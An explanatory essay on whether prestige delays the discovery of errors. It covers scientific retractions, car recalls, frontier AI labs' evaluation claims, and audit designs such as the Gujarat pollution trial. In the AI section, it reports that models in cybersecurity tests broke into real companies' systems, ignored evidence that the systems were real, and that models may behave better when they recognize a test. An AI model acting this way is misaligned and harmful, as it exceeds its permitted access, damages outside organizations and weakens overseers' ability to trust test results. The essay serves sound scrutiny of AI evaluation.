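Suppose a group of famous authors and a group of unknown authors have each published 100 faulty papers. After ten years, critics have found the faults in 20 of the unknown authors' papers, taking two years on average, and in 60 of the famous authors' papers, taking four. A study of retractions would show that the famous authors' faults took twice as long to find, even though critics had found three times as many of them.

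The famous authors' faults might not have taken longer to find at all. Suppose that 20 faults in each group were easy to spot, and that critics found them after two years on average in both. Another 40 in each group were harder. Critics found the famous authors' hard faults after five years on average but never found the unknown authors'. The famous authors' average is then

(20 × 2 + 40 × 5) / 60 = 4 years.

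No fault took longer to find because its author was famous, and 40 came to light that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

A fairer comparison would include the undiscovered faults. If each of these counts as ten years, the time for which it has gone unnoticed so far, the averages become

| | Found | Not found | Average years unnoticed, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown authors | 20 after 2 years | 80 | 8.4 |
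| Famous authors | 60 after 4 years | 40 | 6.4 |

The famous authors now have the shorter delay. The bias can also run in the opposite direction. If deference keeps some famous authors' faults hidden permanently, those faults never enter the data, and the ones that do may have been found quickly.

Furman and colleagues wrote that less prominent science is "far less likely to be acknowledged as false", either because people hold prominent papers to a higher standard or because many faults in obscure papers go unnoticed. Nobody knows whether famous and obscure papers contain faults equally often. If they do, a higher retraction rate with the same average delay means that scrutiny works better on the famous ones.

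The same problem affects trends over time. In *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* (2013), Steen, Casadevall and Fang put the average time to retraction at 32.9 months for 2,047 papers. Palmer's *Retractions Occurring More Quickly* reports that the average fell from 49.8 months for papers from before 2002 to 23.8 months for later ones. But a paper published in 2010 had been public for only about three years when the study appeared, so the study could count its retraction only if it came within that time. Steen and colleagues acknowledged that people might not yet have recognized faults in recent papers. Joëts and Mignon estimate that the delay shrinks by 7 percent with each later year of publication, but their data end in 2023 and have the same limit.

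Researchers could avoid much of this bias by finding faulty papers in a way that doesn't depend on who has attracted critics. For instance, they could run image-checking software on every paper in a set of journals, have experts confirm the faults without seeing the authors' names, and record how long each paper took to be corrected. This would miss faults that the software can't detect, but papers by famous and unknown authors would be checked in the same way.

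### A simulation that favours open data

Joëts and Mignon also simulated how editorial policies might speed up retractions. In their model, the number of faulty papers still in circulation, Z, falls according to

dZ/dt = −(Z − K) / T,

where T is the expected time to retraction and K is the number of papers that will in effect never be retracted. They assumed that each policy would reduce the problem it targeted by 30 percent, then recalculated T. Data transparency, which would require authors to share their data and code, came out best. For papers from North and South America, it cut the time needed to remove half of the faulty papers from 645 days to 570.

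This result comes from a model, as the researchers didn't observe journals before and after they adopted such a policy. The ranking follows almost directly from the earlier estimates. Data problems multiplied the time to retraction by 1.509, so reducing them by 30 percent in the model divides that time by 1.509^0.3, or about 1.13, and 645 divided by 1.13 is about 570. Plagiarism multiplied the time by only 1.125 and problems with results by 1.038, so policies against them were certain to have smaller effects. *The long persistence of retracted 'zombie' papers* (2026), an economics blog's discussion of the published version, likewise argues that the simulated results mostly follow from the assumptions.

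The model also sets K at 5 percent of the initial number of faulty papers. Joëts and Mignon based this on the slowest 5 percent of known retractions, which don't measure how many faults people never find. In the example above, K would be as high as 80 percent for unknown authors if nobody found any more of their faults. The Delft case is better evidence for sharing data, because the unpublished measurements showed what was wrong with the paper.

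### What a retraction costs an eminent author

Authors who expect a retraction to damage them badly have more reason to resist it. In *The Career Effects of Scandal*, Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2015) measured part of that damage by tracking citations to scientists' earlier papers. They compared 376 US medical school faculty members who had a paper retracted with 759 others who had published in the same journals at the same time. They counted citations only to papers published before the retraction and in a different subfield, so that a loss of interest in the retracted topic wouldn't affect the result. After a retraction, citations to these papers fell by about 10 percent relative to the comparison group.

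The reason for a retraction mattered more than the author's status on its own. Citations fell by about 18 percent after misconduct and 8 percent after an honest mistake. Eminent scientists, whom the researchers defined as the top quarter by citations or research funding, saw no larger a drop than others after a mistake. After misconduct, their citations fell by almost 20 percent, apparently more than other scientists' did, but the evidence for that difference is weaker than for the difference between misconduct and mistakes.

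The researchers explain this pattern with Bayes' rule. Let p be the chance, in other scientists' opinion, that an author is reliable, and suppose that unreliable authors have a certain kind of retraction α times as often as reliable ones. After such a retraction, the chance falls to

p / (p + (1 − p)α).

The table shows the drop for two authors, using one value of α for weak evidence of unreliability and another for strong evidence.

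| Initial trust (p) | After weak evidence (α = 2) | After strong evidence (α = 25) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33%, a drop of 17 points | 4%, a drop of 46 points |
| 90% | 82%, a drop of 8 points | 26%, a drop of 64 points |

A good reputation protects an author when the evidence is weak, because readers attribute the retraction to bad luck. Strong evidence removes that protection, and a more trusted author has more to lose. The model roughly matches the observed pattern if scientists treat misconduct as strong evidence and mistakes as weak evidence.

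However, misconduct made up about the same share of retractions among eminent and less eminent scientists. If misconduct were much better evidence of unreliability than other reasons for retraction, and eminent scientists were more reliable, it should have made up a smaller share of their retractions. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that other scientists may overestimate what misconduct reveals, or may hear more about it when the culprit is famous. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) found that retractions of highly cited papers get more attention, and that those papers then lose more citations relative to similar papers that weren't retracted.

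Another study, by Jin and others, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. According to Azoulay and colleagues, it compared co-authors of the same retracted paper and found that senior authors mostly escaped damage while their junior colleagues often suffered badly. That comparison shows who on a team gets the blame, whereas Azoulay and colleagues mostly compared the leaders of different teams. Jin and others also excluded retractions for errors that authors had reported themselves.

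These losses could help reconcile Trikalinos's result with Furman's. An eminent scientist accused of fraud has a lot to lose and often the means to fight, while one who has made an honest mistake loses no more than anyone else by admitting it. Seniority would then lengthen delays mainly in fraud cases. But Azoulay and colleagues measured citations after retraction, not how long authors resisted beforehand, so this is only a plausible explanation.

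### Product recalls and company reputation

Recalls could provide a similar test for companies, but most research on reputation and recalls concerns punishment. Rhee and Haunschild's 2006 study of the US car industry, *The Liability of Good Reputation*, examines whether recalls hurt carmakers more when they have good reputations. A greater penalty might encourage a respected company to make better cars or to put off admitting a defect, and the size of the penalty doesn't show which it does. A review by Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) covers research on how recalls affect sales, share prices and the number of people injured.

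One study of recall timing covered more than 3,100 car recalls in the United States between 1966 and 2013 and found that they came in clusters. According to Carlist.my's *Study Shows Manufacturers Delay Recalls Until They Can Do It Together*, the stock-market penalty for the first company in a cluster could be up to 67 percent larger than for those that followed. Other companies' recalls followed Toyota's 31 percent of the time, and the researchers suggested that rivals like to "hide in the herd" behind a company with an excellent reputation for quality.

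If that is right, a respected company's recall can lead other companies to correct their own faults sooner. It would also mean that those companies knew about defects and waited. But carmakers often buy parts from the same suppliers, so one faulty part could cause a cluster of recalls even if no company had waited for another to go first.

The car data can't settle this, because they don't include the date each company learned of its defect. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety in the United States, doesn't require companies to report that date, according to MotorBiscuit's *Car companies might intentionally report recalls late to help stock prices*. The agency is also short of staff and has to choose which reports of harm to investigate (Damavandi and Astvansh, 2024). Reputation could affect that choice in either direction, since a complaint about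 a trusted brand might look less credible or more newsworthy.

The US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to report the dates when they learned of a defect and when they began the recall. Researchers could use these dates to test whether well-regarded makers of medical products act faster or slower than others once they know of a defect. The test would leave out the time before a company noticed the defect, and it would depend on companies reporting honestly when they learned of it.

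## Frontier AI labs: who found the errors in their evaluations, and when

Frontier AI labs test their own models and publish the results. Once a lab releases a model, outsiders can often rerun those tests within days. They can't test unreleased models or search the lab's internal records, so an error there may last until the lab looks for it or it affects someone outside the lab.

### How a lab's result reaches the public

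Before releasing a model, a lab chooses which benchmarks to run and which rival models to show for comparison. It also chooses the settings, such as the wording of the instructions, how long the model may work on each question and how many attempts it gets. It reports the scores in a system card or a launch post, and journalists, customers and other labs repeat them.

The choice of benchmark and settings can change how good a model looks. Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, beat every rival on a set of difficult health questions in Meta's own tests, according to *Life After Llama*. It trailed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on a coding index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, Artificial Analysis measured Muse Spark at 39.9 percent in its "Thinking" mode, behind GPT-5.4 at 41.6 percent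 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 44.7 percent. Meta reported 58 percent in a different mode. Both figures may be right, but comparing Meta's 58 percent with the rivals' scores from Artificial Analysis would wrongly suggest that Muse Spark had won under equal conditions.

Labs also copy each other's scores. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In 22 of them, some or all of the comparison scores came from other reports. Only eight included reruns of the competing models under a single setup, and only eight included any third-party test. A reader who sees the same score in several reports may count it as several measurements, which is a form of correlation neglect.

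People who repeat a score without checking it may be deferring to the developer, and most scores have only one source. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) found that 98.2 percent of the model-benchmark pairs in its collection had results from only one party. Many of those pairs probably interest very few people, so this doesn't show that readers trusted the developers. But *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) describes scores for the leading models as "predominantly self-reported", and puts the wait for independent verification at weeks to months. Even Epoch AI, a research institute that runs many tests itself, includes some developer-reported scores in its index of overall capability.

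Journalists writing on the day of a launch often have only the lab's figures. Kahn (2026), reporting on Muse Spark for *Fortune*, attributed the scores to Meta and added the condition "if the benchmark results hold". Kahn thus relied on Meta's figures without deferring to them, though others who repeat the claim without the condition would be deferring.

There is less evidence on customers and governments. A company can try several models on its own work before choosing one, which is far easier than checking a sepsis model against months of patient records, but it's unclear how many companies do. Britain's AI Security Institute runs its own tests of leading models. By contrast, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) relied on Meta's disclosure and press reports for the facts when it wrote about a security incident at the company.

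### Five problems in published results

The table covers five well-known problems in published results. The delay is the time from the original claim to the first prominent public account of the problem.

| Claim | Problem | Who found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 beats about 90 percent of people taking the bar exam (March 2023) | Many of the people in the comparison had already failed once | Eric Martínez, an outside researcher | 2 months |
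| FrontierMath launches with no mention of OpenAI's role (November 2024) | OpenAI had paid for it and could see many of the problems | Contributors and other researchers | About 2 months |
| o3 solves over 25 percent of FrontierMath (December 2024) | The released version solved about 10 percent | Epoch AI | 4 months, but 2 days after release |
| Llama 4 Maverick ranks second on Chatbot Arena (April 2025) | Meta hadn't released the version that earned the ranking | Users and the site's operators | Days |
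| SWE-bench Verified is a sound test of coding (August 2024) | Faulty tests and leaked answers | OpenAI, which had created it | 18 months |

Like the retraction figures, these delays cover only errors that someone has found, so they are weak evidence of how long errors in AI evaluations usually last.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had scored around the top 10 percent on a simulated bar exam. On 18 May, Martínez (2023) argued in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* that this ranking was too high.

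Martínez objected mainly to the comparison group. He explains in the journal version (Martínez, 2024) that the 90th-percentile figure came from approximate score conversions for the February exam in Illinois. Many people who take that exam failed the previous July, so they score lower than test-takers in general. The same GPT-4 score would fall below the 69th percentile in July. Martínez estimated that it would be at about the 62nd percentile among first-time test-takers and about the 48th among people who passed.

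VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam rejected his conclusion. A percentile depends on the comparison group, and theirs consisted of real test-takers. But most people who heard that GPT-4 had beaten nine out of ten test-takers would have pictured a typical group of aspiring lawyers, so the July figure or the first-time figure would have been fairer to advertise.

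Martínez was a PhD student and didn't need special access to the model, because his argument rested on exam statistics. Anyone with those statistics could have made it on the day of the launch. The two-month delay was still short compared with the three years before an outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model was published. Meanwhile, others repeated the original claim, including Illinois Tech in its article *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*. Daniel Katz, one of the original researchers, taught there, so the article added no independent support.

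### o3 and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems created by Epoch AI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, could solve more than 25 percent of them, when no other model could solve more than about 2 percent. The problems were unpublished, so the answers shouldn't have been in a model's training data, and the benchmark seemed to come from an organization independent of any lab.

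OpenAI's funding of the FrontierMath benchmark became widely known in January 2025. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI says that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, and admits that it hadn't explained the relationship clearly enough. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known who was funding the work. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3's score. It had agreed verbally not to train its models on them, and Epoch had kept a separate set private.

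None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. Romer's *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* quotes Elliot Glazer of Epoch, who thought the score was legitimate but wrote that "we can't vouch for them until our independent evaluation is complete". Epoch couldn't complete that evaluation while OpenAI kept o3 to itself.

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and Epoch published its test results two days later, according to Crouse (2025) in *OpenAI's o3*. Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* that the model solved about 10 percent of the problems. On a test of around 300 problems, luck would typically move a score of 10 percent by only about 2 points, so chance can't explain the gap from the claimed 25 percent.

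The two scores probably came from different systems. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that the December figure was likely an upper bound from a version that used more computing power. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said at the launch that o3 got over 25 percent in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a lot of computing power for each question. The claim was therefore accurate for a system OpenAI had built, but it misled anyone who expected the same performance from the product. It counts as a failure only if people could reasonably expect the December figure to describe the model they would get.

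Deference explains little of the four-month delay. People questioned the score soon after OpenAI announced it, and Epoch tested the model almost as soon as it could. The delay came mainly from a lack of access, as it had for the critics of Reinhart and Rogoff. OpenAI's fame may even have shortened it, since Epoch would have had less reason to test an unknown company's model quickly.

### Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena

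On the website Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a rating that put one model, Maverick, in second place. Meta said in a note in the announcement that the rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation.

Users noticed that the version of Llama 4 on LMArena behaved differently from the one they could download. This took only days, because they could compare the two versions and many people wanted to try the model. LMArena's operators said that Meta should have made the difference clearer. When they ranked the downloadable version, it came 32nd.

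*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), published later that month, described a problem that was harder to see. Some large companies could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

Picking the best of many uncertain scores makes the winner look better than it is. If all 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. On the site's scale, a model with a 20-point lead should win about 53 percent of votes against its rival, a small advantage that can still change the order when the leading models are close. New votes after the release would shrink the error. Some of the 27 versions were presumably better than others, so part of the winner's lead may have been real.

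*The Leaderboard Illusion* suggests that the leaderboard's problems may have built up gradually through design choices and "concessions to certain large providers". If so, a developer's standing affected the test itself, before there were any results. This need not mean that the operators trusted large companies more. A leaderboard without the most popular models would attract few visitors, so the operators had a practical reason to keep the largest companies happy.

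### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model reads a description of a bug and writes a fix, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024 as an improved version of an earlier one. Three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 problems to remove those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. Labs then reported their scores on the benchmark in many of their launches.

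In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82. Some tests required a particular function name that the description never mentioned. Others checked for features the model had no reason to add.

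These 82 problems make up 16.4 percent of the benchmark, so a model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6 percent. The record was then 80.9 percent, which means labs were competing within a few points of the highest score a model could legitimately earn.

The other fault raised scores. The problems came from public software projects, so their answers could be in a model's training data. OpenAI tested one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and all three could reproduce the original correction or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one showed knowledge of later changes to the software. Because one fault lowered scores and the other raised them, nobody could tell from a score how good a model was at programming.

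The audit probably missed some errors, because it covered problems that o3 often failed, and a test that accepts wrong answers would tend to make a model pass. Outside researchers had also reported leaked solutions and weak tests in SWE-bench before OpenAI's audit, so the table's 18 months overstates how long the problem was unknown. That figure is closer to the time the benchmark's creator took to withdraw its support.

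Any large lab could have done a similar audit, but none had much to gain. A faulty test lowers every lab's score, so correcting it helps competitors about as much as the lab that pays the engineers. This is close to Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma. OpenAI's name may also have reassured people that someone had already checked the problems, which was true, but the check was inadequate.

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, from May 2026, still relied on SWE-bench Verified scores for 34 models in its main analysis, even though the benchmark had been withdrawn.

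### Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

To measure how well their models can attack computers, labs give the models practice targets, usually in an environment cut off from the internet. In 2026 several labs disclosed that models had reached real companies' systems during such tests.

| Lab | When it happened | When and by whom it was noticed | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
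| OpenAI | Unintended internet access from 26 May; outside systems from 9 July | OpenAI team, late May; Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI security alert, 19 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July |
| Anthropic, three incidents | From April | Anthropic review, 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Anthropic review, August | September |
| Meta | Date not given | Tester says it told the labs in late July | 5 August |
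| Google | May | Tester says it told the labs in late July | 18 September |

OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, had reported an intrusion. OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), dates the first signs to late May, when an internal team saw models reaching the internet, which they weren't supposed to do. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant the May finding was, and OpenAI resumed the tests. An alert on 19 July started the investigation that linked its models to Hugging Face the next day.

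OpenAI therefore made a public statement about eight weeks after the first signs, but only one day after it made the connection. The delay resembles the earlier example of users who each see one anomaly and don't combine their evidence, except that these people worked for the same company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the early signs on 26 August, the day OpenAI released its full report. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation that day. Forlini (2026) covered both reports and listed what OpenAI still hadn't disclosed.

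Anthropic began looking at its own records two days after OpenAI's announcement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and had found three incidents by 24 July, the earliest from April. On 27 July Anthropic told the affected organizations it could identify, and on 30 July it published its account. The two organizations it had reached hadn't noticed anything.

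That search missed some runs, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for METR's independent investigation of the incidents. They included a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. METR had not yet examined anything, but its investigation helped to expose this incident because Anthropic had to collect the records. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million records and found no others of similar severity.

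Anthropic also corrected its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend), partly because the models had said they believed the real systems were part of a simulation. In September it wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" on that basis. It now judged that the models had disregarded evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, and it said its tests before release had not warned it of behaviour this serious. The first explanation stood for about six weeks, and no outsider had the full records needed to refute it.

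Meta's incident became public on 5 August. According to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular, an independent company that ran the test. Irregular said it was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed.

Google's case came out last. *The Wall Street Journal* reported on 18 September that Google's Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test by Irregular. Google then confirmed this and said the three companies had been told. Irregular said it had notified all the affected labs in late July, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). If so, Google knew at least seven weeks before the public did.

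The sequence looks like a cluster of recalls among carmakers, which often share suppliers. OpenAI's disclosure clearly prompted Anthropic's search, but Anthropic, Meta and Google also shared a supplier, Irregular. Irregular's independence from the labs did not protect them from this error, because the error was in the setup of Irregular's own tests. Anthropic accepted part of the blame, describing a misunderstanding with Irregular.

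Britain's AI Security Institute, a public body, also reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during its tests. It made the report on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access. It said it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, according to *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026). That figure doesn't show how long the models had been active before anyone noticed.

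### Self-reported and independent scores

Individual cases can't show whether labs usually exaggerate. The best comparison uses GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI compared its own results with the developers' figures for the best model it had tested from each developer it tracks, covering releases from 2023 to 2025. In a later article, Epoch AI says that developers' reported scores on this benchmark match those of independent runs, even though testers word the questions differently and use different settings.

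Epoch's scores were uncertain by about 2 to 3 percentage points, so the comparison could fail to reveal a small exaggeration but would reveal one of 10 points. Epoch has found at least one gap that large. Anthropic reported 65 percent for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI averaged 55 percent, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs of the test. Epoch attributes the gap to different settings, but says that testers often don't report theirs, which makes such explanations hard to check.

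*Evaluation Cards* is less reassuring. Of the 181 results in its collection that more than one party had reported, 94 had scores that differed by more than 5 percent of the scale, or 5 points on a benchmark scored from 0 to 100. This doesn't contradict Epoch's finding, because GPQA Diamond is simple to run, while the setup matters more on the many other tests that let a model use tools or work for hours. The measure also uses the gap between the highest and lowest scores, which tends to grow as more parties report. And a gap doesn't show which party was wrong, or whether the developer reported the higher score.

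Developers do make disagreements harder to resolve. *Evaluation Cards* found that they document their settings less fully than third parties do.

Some evaluation results disagree for reasons that don't involve the developer. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat three models' published results on 14 public benchmarks, in which some scores for individual questions didn't match. On one benchmark, the software had selected different questions for the rerun because the order of the data had changed. A critic who compared only the total scores could have wrongly concluded that the developer had exaggerated.

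Another way to check a score is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the model does worse on them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarizes one such audit, in which scores fell by up to eight percentage points on the new questions. Models that were more likely to reproduce the public questions word for word tended to have larger drops (rank correlation 0.36), as we would expect if they had partly memorized the test. A correlation of that size still leaves most of the variation unexplained. Many of the leading models showed little sign of memorization, and every model could solve at least some of the new questions.

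This evidence doesn't support the idea that famous labs inflate their scores more than others, and if anything it suggests the opposite. But none of these studies groups developers by reputation. Epoch's comparison covers only developers important enough for it to track, so it has no obscure ones to compare them with. The best models also have less room for exaggeration. A lab whose model scores 92 percent can overstate it by at most 8 points, while one whose model scores 40 percent could overstate it by 60. A fair test would compare famous and little-known developers whose models have similar independent scores on the same benchmark.

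### Public models and internal ones

For models that anyone can use, there is a fairly strong case that prestige does not delay the discovery of errors. Epoch tested o3 within two days of its release, and users found the difference between the two versions of Maverick within days. Outsiders want to know how a leading lab's latest model performs, and they can earn attention by showing that it falls short. They may never test a little-known company's model. Testing a chatbot on a public benchmark is also much easier than testing the sepsis model was, since it mainly takes an account and some money.

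Fast verification on popular benchmarks doesn't guarantee fast verification elsewhere. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* estimates that verification generally takes weeks to months. The faults in SWE-bench Verified persisted through many model releases; thousands of people can run a benchmark without any of them reading its tests.

Labs have also found and disclosed faults that no outsider could have seen. Only Anthropic had its test records, and neither of the organizations it reached had noticed an intrusion. Without its review, the public might never have learned of the incidents. OpenAI first suspected leaked answers because of GPT-5.2's performance and written reasoning, then published evidence against its own model and its competitors' models. If it had wanted only to protect its reputation, it could have quietly stopped reporting the benchmark.

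These disclosures weren't entirely spontaneous. Hugging Face reported the intrusion before OpenAI explained it, Anthropic began its review only after that, and the public learned of Google's incident through the press. Counting disclosures is also a poor way to compare labs, because a lab that searched less thoroughly would have fewer incidents to report. Anthropic has reported more incidents of this kind than Meta, but it has also described a search of 481 million records.

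In the rule s · d · B > c, the chance d that an outsider's check would find the fault is close to zero for internal models, so the check isn't worth making however much the outsider distrusts the lab. This applied to the version of o3 that scored over 25 percent in December and to the research models involved in the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's internal comparisons of AlphaChip with commercial software are a similar case.

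Outsiders often cannot repeat a lab's safety tests without the lab's help, even when the model is public, because labs run them with the usual safeguards switched off or on versions they never release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's safety policy 25 percent for its commitments to have third parties replicate its evaluations. In the policy, OpenAI promised to work with outside testers "when available and feasible" if it decided that a model needed deeper testing.

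Some labs let outsiders examine their internal evidence. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users' or developers' work. METR thought the report mostly presented its evidence clearly but criticized the reasoning in several places. It mainly disagreed about whether Anthropic's tests were sensitive enough to detect bad behaviour, since a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. Anthropic couldn't have told METR about the January incident, which involved an early version of the same model, because it didn't discover it until August.

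## Audit and replication designs that have been tested

METR could examine Anthropic's evidence only because the company let it. In many industries, outside examiners are even more dependent, because the organization they audit also chooses and pays them. A large randomized trial has tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditors. Several programmes now check published research without waiting for a critic. Most of this evidence is about how accurate the checks were, and little of it addresses whether the checkers had been deferring to anyone.

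### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons each year and sent the readings to the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing inaccurate reports.

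Audit prices suggested that the safeguards weren't working. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost around 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the samples they reported on.

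The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. They randomly assigned about half the plants to the new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the rest in the old one. Under the new system, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. If the colleges picked visits independently, an auditor who made ten had an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one repeated.

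In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants in the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors seem to have written down a figure just under the limit without measuring anything, which made some clean plants look dirtier than they were.

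The table covers all the main pollutants. It shows, in percentage points, how much more often the auditors reported a reading within the legal limit than the colleges did.

| Pollutants | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 27.3 | 10.7 |
| Air | 31.1 | −3.4 |
| All | 28.8 | 5.4 |

The new system removed about 80 percent of the false reports of compliance. For air pollution the gap disappeared, but auditors still reported some water pollution as legal when it wasn't.

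Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new system, so better auditors don't explain the improvement. These firms evidently knew how to measure pollution and did so when the new system gave them a reason to.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

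The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, because accurate reports put the worst polluters at the greatest risk. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit.

The size of the reduction is less certain than the change in reporting. A few plants in the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1 percent of readings cuts the estimated effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the high readings were genuine, because those plants had poor records and other samples from them were also bad.

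### Which parts of the new system worked

The researchers introduced the changes together because they had too few plants to test each one separately. They can therefore attribute the more honest reports to the changes as a whole, but have only indirect evidence about the effect of each one.

The best evidence concerns paying auditors for accuracy. Reported pollution under the new system fell during the first year, probably because plants were becoming cleaner. It then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the old system, when the bonuses began. The researchers didn't randomize the timing of the bonuses, so another change for these auditors at the start of 2010 could have contributed to the jump.

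The evidence for repeat visits is weaker. When the colleges began visiting plants in the old system, audit firms with a recently revisited client became more accurate at other plants in that system, apparently because they realized that someone might check those readings too.

Higher fees alone would probably have achieved little. Audit firms that earned more under the new system still filed false reports when they worked under the old one, so lack of money wasn't what kept them from measuring. The effect of random assignment has not been estimated separately, but the other changes would probably have had less effect without it. When plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in business even if someone repeats a fifth of the readings.

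Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the new system at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at about $7,300, although they call these figures tentative and the benefit depends on uncertain estimates of the harm from pollution. The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started to collude with the auditors they were checking.

Deference had little to do with the original problem. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the old reports were unreliable, and the regulator only skimmed those reports. The plants were small or medium-sized businesses, and there is no sign that auditors were in awe of them. The trial therefore shows how to stop auditors from pleasing a client, but stopping them from trusting a famous client may be a different problem.

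Repeat measurements should help with both problems, since they reveal a wrong reading whatever the auditor's motive. But they only work if the second checker doesn't defer to prestige either, and assessing a scientific paper takes more judgement than measuring water from a pipe.

### Rating agencies that the issuer pays

Credit rating agencies show what can happen when the people being judged are also valuable customers. An issuer, such as a bank that wants to sell bonds, usually pays an agency to rate them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers sold bonds backed by large pools of mortgages. They divided each deal into slices, called tranches, that would take losses in a fixed order, and the safest tranches got the top rating, AAA.

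Suppose an issuer sells $100 million of these bonds. If the agency rates $80 million of them AAA, the other $20 million absorbs the first losses. If it rates $90 million AAA, only $10 million is left to absorb them. With losses of $15 million, the AAA bonds lose nothing under the stricter rating and $5 million under the more generous one.

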